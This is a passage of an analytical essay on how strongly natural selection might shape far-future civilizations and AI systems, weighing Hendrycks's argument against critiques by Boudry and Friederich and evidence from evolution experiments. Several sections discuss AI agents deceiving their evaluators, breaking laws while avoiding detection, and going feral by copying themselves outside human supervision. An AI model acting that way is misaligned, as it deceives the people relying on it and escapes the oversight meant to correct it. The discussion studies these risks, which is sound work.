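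The starting probability therefore matters a lot, and Friederich and Wenmackers think it is very hard to say what it should be. They adapt an objection that the philosopher Dennis Dieks made to the doomsday argument. To run the calculation, a person has to imagine knowing which stars will have habitable planets, and for how long, while not knowing that humanity lives 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Nobody has been in that position, so nobody has a considered opinion about what would seem likely to someone in it.

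They also show that similar reasoning can count against grabby civilizations. If such civilizations are coming, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to one, far later than now. Suppose that only one observer in a billion would then live in an early civilization like ours, compared with one in 1,000 without grabby civilizations, as in the example above. Finding ourselves in an early civilization would be a million times less likely if the forecast is right. Both arguments use the same evidence about the sky and the date, and differ only in whether we count ourselves as a random early civilization or as a random observer.

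*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), a paper in Olson's line of work, removes this conflict by adopting the self-indication assumption, which gives a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers it implies. In the first example, this makes the hypothesis without grabby civilizations 1,000 times more likely at the start, which exactly cancels the likelihood ratio. In the second, it makes the grabby hypothesis a million times more likely and again cancels the ratio. In both examples, our early date is no evidence about whether grabby civilizations are coming. Philosophers disagree about the assumption, so anyone who relies on our early date as evidence is taking a side in that dispute.

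Friederich and Wenmackers next consider how plausible the forecast is on its own. They break it into five properties that the dominant civilizations must all have:

- They expand close to the maximum possible speed.
- They last, at least until they meet others like themselves.
- They visibly change the regions they hold.
- They prevent new civilizations from arising there.
- They arise at a rate that follows a power law.

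Each additional property a forecast assumes makes it less probable. Interstellar travel might be impossible, or intelligent life might be so rare that expanding civilizations never meet. A technology that every civilization discovers might destroy them all. Sagan and Newman might also be right that a civilization can't both expand fast and last long.

In the most original part of the critique, Friederich and Wenmackers argue that selection could favor civilizations that are hard to detect. Fast expansion needs a lot of energy, which is one reason to expect visible changes. But building huge structures around stars takes time, and small probes might run on fuel from planets instead. Civilizations that want to keep spreading after they meet others can try either to eliminate them or to coexist, and only coexistence can benefit both sides. A civilization that has stripped its territory has less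 to offer a neighbor, reveals its location, and may look like a threat. The most widespread civilizations might therefore leave few visible marks, and might even let new civilizations arise in the space they hold.

They call these reasons "admittedly highly speculative", and the reasons have a gap. Selection for getting along with rivals can't begin until rivals meet, which takes hundreds of millions of years in the 2021 model. Until then, a civilization would have to restrain itself because it foresaw the meeting, and a faster, less careful branch at the edge could outrun it. This isn't a problem if restraint doesn't slow expansion, as with small probes that need little fuel. They conclude that confidence about the future of life in the universe is misplaced, including confidence that grabby civilizations won't arise.

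### Replies and later models

Hanson and colleagues had already answered part of the critique in 2021. They argued that if grabby civilizations alter their regions only subtly, but we would still notice living inside one, the model loses only its estimate of how fast these civilizations expand. Astronomers could then look for faint circular borders in the sky. Their answer doesn't cover the possibility that we live inside such a region without knowing it.

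Friederich and Wenmackers ask readers to interpret the results of modeling cautiously, but they do not call it futile. They accept that any forecast specific enough to simulate will look improbable beforehand. Their list of five properties was easy to write because Hanson and colleagues had stated their assumptions. Sagan and Newman's prose is harder to check. Readers have to look closely to notice that their first argument requires restraint from "every state and every individual".

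That requirement is a serious weakness. Friederich and Wenmackers concede that an obstacle that is merely hard to pass does not stop selection if enough civilizations get past it, because those few will dominate. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the absence of aliens by assuming that they all behave alike.

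In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) uses a deliberately simple model to estimate how common expanding civilizations would need to be to have occupied half the universe by now. The model includes their expansion speed, the rate at which they arise and the earliest date they could arise, but makes no assumption about hard steps or visible changes. If expanders move at a tenth of light speed and could first arise 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the required rate is about one per million galaxies. Near light speed, one per billion galaxies would be enough. An obstacle can stop almost all civilizations and still leave that many expanders. But if our untouched surroundings are typical, expanders must have been at least roughly this rare, which is some evidence for obstacles that almost no civilization passes.

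In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) also challenge the assumption of hard steps. They propose that there may have been none, and that humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They say they have not falsified the older model, and concede that the usual candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as it predicts. If they are right, the 2021 model's reason for using a high power no longer holds. Our date could still look early, because in Hanson and colleagues' calculations we rank among the first 1% whenever small stars are as suitable as large ones and some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years.

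Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports a proposal by the astronomer Sergey Popov that civilizations that let AI make their decisions would give up large-scale expansion, because prestige and romance are irrational motives for it. Ivliev replies that expansion would still make sense as insurance against disaster. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed has only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and probes at that speed could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. But Ivliev expects this expansion to be quiet and closely controlled, with the launching civilization able to shut down any probe. Such control would leave little variation for selection to act on, so Ivliev's expanders need not become like Hanson's.

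### Which conclusions survive

To turn the comparison into a test, a reader can write down each conclusion that a decision depends on and check it against every model whose key assumption nobody can currently rule out. The table does this for four of these models. For Friederich and Wenmackers, it uses the quiet, coexisting expanders.

| Conclusion | Papagiannis | Hanson, 1998 model | Hanson and colleagues | Friederich and Wenmackers, quiet case |
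|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanders hold most of the space within reach | No | Only at the edge | Yes | Yes |
| Long-lasting civilizations visibly change their regions | No | Mostly not | Yes | No |
| Earth could lie in a region that expanders have already reached | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The sky could look as it does now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The types that last differ from the mix at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

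The conclusions in the top three rows reverse when the model changes, and each reversal points to an assumption worth investigating, such as whether colonies are feasible or whether using resources leaves visible marks. The two conclusions that don't reverse are much weaker. Every model is consistent with what we see in the sky today, so the sky alone can't tell us which one is right. The last row supports a claim like the one in *The convergent path to the stars*, a forum review which argues that races and filters narrow the range of values among those who shape spacefaring civilizations, but the models disagree about which values remain.

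Anyone can contradict a conclusion by adding a far-fetched model, so a model that needs all civilizations to behave identically should count for little. Agreement between models is weak support if they share an assumption. Olson and Hanson both infer fast expansion from the lack of visible aliens, so both inferences fail if expanders are hard to see.

The same test works on advice. Friederich and Wenmackers note that the grabby forecast might seem to be a reason to expand quickly, before others suppress us. That advice reverses under their quiet alternative, where a conspicuous rush could provoke the neighbors, and under Papagiannis's assumptions, where rushing would use up resources that a civilization needs to last. The advice to avoid self-destruction passes the test, because in all four models a civilization has to survive before it can spread or settle down.

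## Estimating how strong the selection would be

Defenders of far-future selection forecasts can answer this disagreement between models by saying that evolutionary logic holds whatever the details. Hendrycks, for example, argues that we can predict some traits of future AI systems without knowing how engineers will build them, just as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity and biologists worked out evolution long before they knew about DNA. He concludes that, since evolution by natural selection is certain once a few basic conditions hold, the remaining question is how intense the pressure will be.

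He is right about the direction, as long as Lewontin's three conditions hold and the environment stays the same. But he leaves open how long a takeover would need, which matters most to someone with a decision to make. People who predicted eclipses could work out the intervals from records of earlier ones. From evolutionary logic alone, we can't work out whether a takeover needs a century or a billion years.

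### How a small advantage grows

The selection coefficient, s, is one type's proportional fitness advantage over another per generation. If type A leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that type B leaves, s is 1%. Each generation multiplies the ratio of A to B by (1 + s), so after n generations it has grown by a factor of (1 + s)^n.

A forecaster who correctly predicts that type A will be fitter than type B still needs to estimate the size of the advantage to predict how common each will be. Over 1,000 generations, an advantage of 1% per generation multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 21,000, while an advantage of 0.01% multiplies it by about 1.1. If the two types started out equally common, B has nearly vanished in the first case but still makes up 47.5% of the population in the second.

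When s is small, the result depends almost entirely on s times n. If s times n is well below 1, selection has changed very little, and if it is 10, the ratio has grown about 22,000-fold. A type that starts as one in a million reaches half of the population when s times n is about 14. That takes about 1,400 generations if s is 1% and about 138,000 if s is 0.01%. If each generation of star colonies lasts 30 years, as in the worked example of Hanson's settlement model, these are about 42,000 years and 4 million years.

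The formula assumes that s never changes. Suppose instead that A alternates between a 50% advantage and a 40% disadvantage from one generation to the next. Its average advantage is 5%, but the ratio of A to B changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two generations, so after 100 generations it has fallen to about a two-hundredth of its original value. Assadi gives a reason to think that advantages do shift. When technology changes quickly, a practice that is advantageous at one level of technology may stop being so before it has had time to spread. This may be why choice and imitation seem to matter more than selection today, and selection could become stronger again if technological change slows down.

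### The Price equation

Copying is seldom perfect, and the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, takes this into account. Suppose each member of a population has an amount z of some trait and leaves w offspring, with averages z̄ and w̄. Then

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z), the covariance of offspring number and trait, is the selection term, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(w Δz), the transmission term, averages the difference between each parent's trait and its offspring's, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

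Suppose half of a group of colonies spend 60% of their resources on expansion and leave 1.1 successors each on average, while the other half spend 40% and leave 0.9. The selection term is then 1 percentage point, so if new colonies spent the same share as their parents, the average share would rise from 50% to 51% in one generation. If every new colony instead spends one point less than its parent, perhaps because settlers like comfort, the transmission term is −1 and the average stays at 50%. If founders design each new colony to spend two points less, the average falls to 49%, even though the colonies that spend more on expansion still leave more successors.

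Copying errors can also keep a fitter type from taking over the whole population. Suppose A has a 1% advantage over B, but in every generation a fixed share of A's copies turn out as B. If that share is 0.1%, A levels off at about 90% of the population. At 0.5% it levels off at about half, and at 1% it dies out.

Hendrycks points out that the Price equation does not refer to genetics, so it applies to AI systems as readily as to animals. But the equation holds exactly whether a population is gaining or losing a trait, and nobody can use it to predict anything without first estimating both of its terms.

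### The case for strong selection

Hendrycks expects the selection pressure on AI systems to be high. Companies, armies and individuals will adapt AI agents to their own purposes, which creates variation. Developers will base new agents on old ones or imitate them, which amounts to inheritance. Fitness will differ because people will copy the agents that work best and drop the others. He thinks an agent told only to avoid getting caught will tend to do better than one told never to break the law, because it has more options, and that companies that insist on the stricter rule will fall behind. He says the pressure will be most intense if AI systems adapt fast, if there are many different ones, and if companies or countries compete hard.

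Hendrycks also suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime. With a billion generations, an advantage of one part in a hundred million would be enough for one type to replace the other almost completely. But a generation in the growth formula is a round of copying in which the better type leaves more copies. Editing a program a thousand times an hour doesn't produce a thousand such rounds unless something tests each version against its rivals. If customers need a month to find out which of two agents is better, an 80-year lifetime holds 960 rounds. A steady 1% advantage would still multiply the ratio of the better agent to the worse one by about 14,000. His argument therefore doesn't depend on billions of generations, but it does depend on the advantage being steady and belonging to the selfish agents.

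*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post, extends the argument to spacefaring civilizations in general. The author calls it trivially true that the most expansive values will become more common but is "pretty uncertain about the significance of the selection effect".

The post's author expects selection among agents within a civilization to matter far more than selection among civilizations, unless a civilization's values become fixed early. The growth formula suggests this because one civilization may contain thousands of lineages that go through thousands of generations, while whole civilizations may spread only once before they run into each other. With so few rounds, only a very large difference in expansiveness would matter. A commenter added that if even mildly expansionist civilizations can travel at close to the speed of light, the most extreme ones can barely go any faster.

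The author gives two reasons to expect strong selection within civilizations. Advanced AI could speed the process up, and the agents who compete to settle space probably won't be as free as many people now are to value almost anything. Hanson has called the present "the dream time" because of this freedom. Assadi gives an economic argument for why it may not last. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising. Population growth could then push it back to subsistence, leaving people little to spend on anything but survival.

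In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and said he didn't understand why Hendrycks found a series of verbal arguments so convincing. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, so Cowen asked for one here. He wanted it to assume that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that people can give AIs contracts that tie rewards to results, as they do with employees. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would itself select against shirking.

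Even a model with two made-up numbers shows why the request matters. Suppose customers copy deceptive agents 5% more often than honest ones in each round, because deceptive agents please them more, but also catch and discard some of the deceptive ones. If they catch 3% per round, the ratio of deceptive to honest agents grows each round by a factor of 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.019, and rises about sixfold over 100 rounds. If they catch 6%, the factor is about 0.987, and the ratio falls to about a quarter of its starting value. Hendrycks's verbal argument is consistent with both results.

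Hendrycks partly agrees with Cowen, since he lists usefulness to the user among the traits that spread, but he also lists seeming useful. He argues that once AI systems know more than the people judging them, people will reward the answers they expect rather than the true ones. If so, the share of deceptive agents that customers catch would fall as the agents became more capable, and deception that had been dying out could start to spread. Whether it does depends on how fast inspection methods improve, which neither writer estimates.

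### Breeders and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that selfish traits will therefore win. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical natural selection, offspring inherit from a few parents, and changes are small and unplanned. AI developers, by contrast, borrow features from one another, replace whole designs at once, and choose changes because they expect them to work.

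Boudry and Friederich think dog breeding is a better comparison. Dogs meet the three conditions too, but people decide which dogs breed. A dog that attacks people often doesn't get to reproduce, and many breeds have become meek as a result. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. On their reading, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. In the Price equation, a breeder controls the selection term by deciding which systems get copied, and the transmission term by redesigning the copies.

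Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not guarantee safety, because people have bred some dogs to fight, and armies may want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that it would be gravely dangerous if AI systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources. But they doubt that superintelligent systems would leave their own development to blind selection when they could plan it.

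Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with breeding and replies that AI developers can't freely choose which traits to select, because a developer who selects against useful but selfish traits may lose to a competitor who doesn't. He regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection, whoever formally makes the choices. It may also be too late to select against a system once people depend on it.

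Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, citing aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed hard. Passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But airline passengers are themselves harmed in a crash, whereas a company whose AI agent quietly breaks the law on its behalf may profit while others bear the harm. Customers in that position won't select for safety, so regulators and courts would have to. Boudry and Friederich's other example, nuclear power, suggests that strict regulation can do this, although they concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor and that its designers understand it less well.

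Their point about borrowing is weaker. They say that natural selection has less effect when developers share improvements across lineages. This is true of selection between whole systems, but a feature that every company can copy may spread faster than one that passes only from parent to offspring. For example, borrowing would help spread a manipulative feature that won customers.

Boudry restated the argument in 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, answering a paper that warns that AI systems may soon be able to evolve. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry treats this as much the same distinction as his own and disagrees mainly about how close the ecosystem scenario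 is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. The principle may justify acting now, but it doesn't make strong selection more likely.

### Settlers who wait

Selection among star colonies could be weak if settlers with very different values behaved alike while they were expanding. Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two civilizations that start out near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could almost keep pace by expanding at nearly full speed until they had reached the most distant galaxies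 available, and only then turning their resources to happy lives.

He thought this patience would put the Eudaimonians at almost no disadvantage. A probe that builds copies of itself would already need to carry a huge library of technology and astronomy. Instructions about what to do at the end might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. While the Locusts traveled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which is negligible compared with the random differences in distances between stars. If we treat that trillionth, very roughly, as a selection coefficient, a billion hops of 10 light years would change the ratio of the two civilizations by about 0.1%.

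Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, which limits n. Without that limit, even an advantage of a trillionth would eventually determine the outcome.

Shulman also argued that probes could copy their instructions far more accurately than living things copy their genes. Suppose the instructions and library fill an exabyte, or 8 × 10^18 bits, and one bit in ten billion goes wrong each time a probe copies them, which is about the highest mutation rate per base pair that Boudry and Friederich cite for complex cells. Each copy would then contain about 800 million errors. If every probe carried three copies and settled each bit by majority vote, and errors struck the copies independently, there would be only about one error every four generations. With five copies there would almost never be any. But accurate copying protects Locusts as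 well as Eudaimonians, so it would keep a patient lineage from turning into something else without helping it against rivals that were different from the start.

In the comments, someone who was evidently Hanson agreed that patient settlers could get a large share if they controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but added that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another commenter raised conditions that are harder to dismiss. Mutant lineages must not be able to do much better at the front, settlers must be able to defend what they hold without spending everything on defense, and somebody must take the trouble to build the instructions in.

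Waiting also works only for some values. Settlers can postpone creating happy lives, but a refusal to do harm constrains them from the start. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* imagined that reaching mature technology might require running programs that suffer. Civilizations that refused to run them would fall behind those that didn't care, and waiting wouldn't help them. Selection may therefore be very weak against values about what to do with resources, but strong against rules about how to get them.

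Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in his 2013 post "Why might the future be good?" that selection favors patience. If each generation shapes the next, the people who care most about the distant future will have the most influence over it, and preferences about one's own life will eventually die out. He thought these people's values were only modestly worse than his own, so he expected the future to go well.

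*Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of the post, uses the replicator equation, in which a group's share of the population rises whenever it spreads faster than average. In its example, people who are patient and share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while the indifferent majority spreads at 1. With no other groups, the patient altruists take over. The critique then adds fanatics who also care intensely about the distant future, start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8. The altruists climb to just over 20% and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing.

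These rates are invented, and the critic concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. But the altruists lose if any fanatical group spreads faster than they do over the long run, and the critic sees no principled way to estimate whether one will. People who worry about the distant future may also act less boldly, because they are more aware of how badly a bold action could turn out.

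A defender of Christiano could answer that patient groups of every kind have reason to adopt the same strategy of saving and expanding. If they do, s among them is close to zero, and each keeps roughly its starting share. Selection would then remove impatient groups without determining which patient values prevail, so the starting mix would matter a great deal. Trying to influence that mix would be more worthwhile than under strong selection, but the outcome could still be bad.

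### Lock-in and coordination

Lock-in can also end selection before a type takes over. In this state, values or institutions are so firmly fixed that selection no longer changes them. Suppose a type has a 1% advantage and each generation brings a 1% chance of lock-in. Lock-in then has an even chance of happening within 69 generations, by which time the ratio of that type to the others has only doubled. If the chance of lock-in is 0.01% per generation, it takes about 6,900 generations to reach an even chance, and the type will have taken over long before then. As a rough rule, lock-in is likely to prevent a takeover only if its chance per generation is at least as large as the type's advantage, s.

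Assadi weighs the prospects of each of the three routes out of an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Societies have moved some way toward one, from foraging bands to cities to empires and a global economy. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

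Groups can also coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They enforced the system themselves. Countries have similarly coordinated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi considers whether rivals could one day build machines together to enforce their agreements, but cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest as a warning. Programmers in the contest competed to hide deliberate flaws in code that looked correct, and the task that year was to check nuclear warheads for a disarmament treaty. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

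Strong defenses would let people ignore their competitors. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islanders, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. But by then selection within each group would have had plenty of time to work.

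Advanced AI could make lock-in easier. Assadi notes that people die and their successors disagree with them, but AI systems need not age, error correction could preserve their goals, and overseers could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. This requires an overseer who can recognize and reverse drift. It also requires protection from rivals whose systems adapt freely, so error correction may not be enough without one of the three routes. Lock-in also does not undo the effects of earlier selection. Assadi observes that if competition has changed what the dominant actors want, the future they choose will reflect that change.

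### The four quantities to estimate

An assessor who wants to know how strong selection would be has to estimate four quantities for the particular trait in the forecast:

1. **The fitness difference.** How much faster does the type spread per generation, after allowing for rivals who imitate it or postpone their other aims? Is the advantage likely to keep the same sign as technology changes?
2. **The number of generations.** How many rounds of copying will there be in which the difference affects who gets copied? Calendar time is a poor guide to this, and so is the speed at which a program can be edited.
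3. **Copying accuracy.** What share of copies lose the trait, through error or deliberate redesign? If the share is as large as the fitness difference, the type will not take over.
4. **The chance that lock-in comes first.** How likely is it in each generation that a government, an agreement, a strong defense or a fixed design will stop selection, and is that chance larger or smaller than the fitness difference?

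Most honest estimates will be wide ranges. If an assessor can say only that s lies between 0.01% and 1% and that n lies between 1,000 and 100,000, their product could be anything from 0.1 to 1,000, which covers everything from a barely visible change to complete replacement. If the whole range lay above 14, a type that began as one in a million would end up with at least half the population, provided that copying was accurate and nothing locked in first. More work on s would then be wasted, and the assessor should turn to copying and lock-in.

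For AI systems, some of this could become measurable. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They propose that risk assessors check whether a deployed system has acquired the ability to evolve. Nobody can do the same for star colonies, so estimates for them will rest on models and analogies for a long time.

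The four estimates also depend on one another. Digital copying allows more generations per century, but it also allows error correction that could preserve a fixed set of values. An assessor who raises the estimate of n because future agents will be digital should therefore consider raising the chance of lock-in too.

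## Checking the record of similar forecasts

Nobody can measure selection among star colonies, so an assessor has to look at how similar forecasts have turned out. Biologists have tried to predict how living populations will evolve, which also involves selection but over much shorter times. Other experts have tried to predict politics, population and technology decades ahead. Those forecasts involve people who plan and imitate one another, as future settlers presumably would.

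### Repeatability and prediction

When biologists call evolution predictable, they can mean that it is repeatable or that its course can be forecast. It is repeatable if several populations that start out the same and live in the same conditions end up alike. Forecasting is harder, because someone has to say what a population will do before it does it, and even a perfectly repeatable process can surprise everyone the first time. Humanity will settle the stars only once, if at all, so a forecaster can't learn the outcome by watching an earlier run.

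Repeatability also depends on the level of detail. When biologists let identical populations of microbes evolve side by side, most single-letter changes in the DNA turn up in only one population. But the mutations tend to fall in the same genes, and the populations' abilities change in similar ways. Separate populations of a germ evolve similar resistance to the same antibiotic. Two patients with the same type of cancer usually have few mutations in common, yet both tumors will have become resistant to the process that kills damaged cells. This happens because many mutations have the same effect. A change at any of a great many places in a gene can disable it, and selection acts on the loss wherever the change occurred.

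The values of future settlers may be harder to predict than their behavior, just as the DNA changes behind drug resistance are harder to predict than the resistance itself. Selection at the leading edge acts on what colonists do, and colonists might race outward because of a religious creed, fear of rivals or curiosity. A forecaster could be right that fast settlers will hold the edge without knowing which of these motives will drive them, but most people who worry about the far future care about the motives.

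### Chance and missing data

Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*, discuss two explanations for why predictions of evolution fail. Evolution may be partly random, because mutations arise by chance and luck affects which individuals leave offspring. Or selection may follow regular rules, but biologists may have too little data to predict its course. Both explanations can be true, but better data can help only with the second.

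Two long studies of wild animals illustrate the problem. One species of stick insect has a striped and an unstriped form, and birds and other predators tend to concentrate on whichever is more common, so the rarer form spreads until it becomes common itself. Past frequencies predict later ones very well, with an r² of about 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. For the beaks of Darwin's finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, the figure is only about 0.14. Biologists understand the selection on the finches well, but nobody can forecast the droughts that change the mix of small and large seeds, which determines which beaks work best.

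The finches are a better guide than the stick insects to the problem of forecasting far-future selection. A forecaster might understand exactly how colonies compete and still fail, because the outcome depends on conditions nobody can foresee, such as how fast ships will fly or how well colonies can defend themselves.

Gompert, Flaxman and colleagues (2022), in *Laplace’s demon in biology*, work out when ignorance limits a prediction more than chance does. They start with a gene that has two variants and look one generation ahead. Let p be the share of one variant, s its selection coefficient, and N the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that breed. Ignorance matters more when

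var(s) × p(1 − p) > 1/(2N)

where var(s) is the variance of the scientist's estimate of s. If the two variants are equally common and N is 1,000, ignorance is the bigger problem whenever the standard error of the estimate is more than about 4.5 percentage points. If N is a million, the threshold falls to about 0.14 percentage points. Few biologists can measure selection in the wild that precisely.

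The longer the forecast, the more an error in s, the strength of selection, matters relative to chance. An error in s recurs every generation, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of generations. Chance effects partly cancel out, so they grow only with the square root. Future colonists would presumably form enormous populations and compete for many generations, which suggests that critics have a stronger case when they say the inputs are guesses than when they say history is random. Chance would matter most at the start, when a few ships might carry the ancestors of everybody at the edge of settlement.

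Gompert and colleagues reach an encouraging conclusion for biology, because researchers can estimate the selection coefficient s more precisely by running larger experiments. Forecasters of star colonies can't improve their estimates this way because they have no experiments to enlarge.

### Lenski's bacteria

The longest test of forward prediction comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one strain. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* summarizes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows back in six or seven generations. They also freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. According to Michigan State University (2025), the experiment had reached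 82,000 generations when it returned there from Texas.

The researchers measure fitness as a population's growth rate divided by that of a competitor in the same flask. It rose quickly at first and then more slowly. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* attributes the slowdown partly to diminishing returns, since a helpful mutation gives a smaller advantage to bacteria that are already well adapted. Two simple curves describe the pattern, with t as the number of generations and w as fitness relative to the ancestor:

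- **With a ceiling:** w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431), which levels off at about 1.70.
- **Without a ceiling:** w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, which rises forever, but ever more slowly.

When Lenski's group fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the curve with a ceiling underestimated later fitness, while the curve without one predicted it accurately. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested both curves on new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. They fitted the curves to the first 50,000 generations and ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations.

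| Generations | Forecast gain, with ceiling | Forecast gain, without ceiling | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

This is an impressive result, since all nine populations became fitter and a formula with two fitted numbers came close to predicting by how much. But the conditions were very favorable for forecasting. The temperature and the food stayed the same, no other species interfered, and the researchers could average over nine populations.

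Even so, the choice of curve matters greatly over longer periods. At 60,000 generations the curves give 1.65 and 1.72, a difference of about 4%. At a million generations, which would take more than 400 years of daily transfers, they give about 1.70 and 2.25. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), a study of how mutations affect one another's value in this experiment, finds that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between competing models. Anyone forecasting selection over a million years is in a worse position, because several models may fit everything observable today and diverge later.

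No one could have forecast from either curve that some of the bacteria would also evolve the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the broth that the ancestral strain cannot use as food under these conditions. Cells in one of the twelve populations evolved this ability after 15 years, and their descendants took over that population and then diversified. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, reported that after 30 years it was still the only population to have evolved the ability.

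Suppose that just before the change, a biologist had tried to estimate the chance that any of the twelve populations would evolve the ability to eat citrate in the next 15 years. The record covered 180 population-years without a single case. By a standard statistical rule, that record is compatible with any rate from zero to about one case per 60 population-years. It therefore barely narrowed the estimate, since the chance over the next 15 years could have been anywhere from zero to about 95%.

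Selection theory implied that citrate eaters would spread once they existed, because they had a large food supply to themselves. It could not be used to predict when, or even whether, they would appear. Lenski and colleagues had to leave this population out of their test because the standard way of measuring fitness no longer works on it. The good scores in the table therefore come only from populations in which nothing so disruptive had happened.

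### Influenza

Flu evolution is harder to predict than that of bacteria in a flask because the virus changes its own environment. People who catch a strain become at least partly immune to it, so a successful strain loses its advantage as it spreads. Mutations that help the virus escape immunity also tend to make its proteins less stable, and later mutations restore stability.

One forecasting model scores families of related strains on immune escape and stability, then projects which families will grow. In yearly forecasts of A/H3N2 flu from 2004 to 2016, it did better than a model without selection, but its forecasts were useful only for about a year ahead. That is still valuable because health officials choose the strains for the northern winter's vaccine in February.

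If one flu infection leads to the next in about three days, a year is roughly 120 rounds of infection. Lenski's group predicted the fitness of bacteria tens of thousands of generations ahead, so the number of generations alone can't explain how far ahead a forecast will hold. The flu forecasters had excellent data and a sound theory of selection, but the strains' advantages kept shifting. Rival settlers who adapt to one another's tactics might be more like flu strains than like bacteria growing alone in a flask.

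### The Amish

The Amish are a human example of one group steadily outgrowing its neighbors. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026 and states that the population doubles about every 20 years. Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. Almost all of the growth comes from within the community.

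If the Amish population kept doubling every 20 years, it would reach about 13.8 billion in 300 years, more than the number of people alive today. After 1,000 years there would be more than three million Amish for every square meter of land on Earth. Something will slow the growth long before then, but a forecaster can't work out from the trend what that will be or when it will happen.

The recent growth of the Amish population is well documented. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) puts the population at 177,910 in 2000 and 410,955 in 2025, a doubling time of about 21 years. *How Do I Count Thee?* calculated doubling times for settlements, households, church districts and ordained men, and most were within a few years of 20. A forecaster who predicted in 2000 that the Amish population would more than double in 25 years would have been right.

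But small differences in the growth rate have enormous effects over centuries. The 2026 profile's figures imply a doubling time of about 22 years since 2017, and about 28 years at the latest year's pace. Over 300 years, the 28-year pace would lead to about 680 million Amish, a twentieth of the first estimate. How researchers count also matters. In *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, Donnermeyer (2015) complained that writers often cite a doubling time without saying where it came from, and that some estimates count church districts instead of people. In the latest year, the number of districts grew fast enough to double in 13 years.

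The growth also depends on children joining the church. With five children per couple and 85% of them joining, every two parents produce 4.25 new members, slightly more than a doubling per generation. If only 40% joined, two new members would replace every two parents and growth would stop, even with families as large as today's. In the Price equation, this would be a change in the transmission term, and a forecaster who looked only at family size would miss it.

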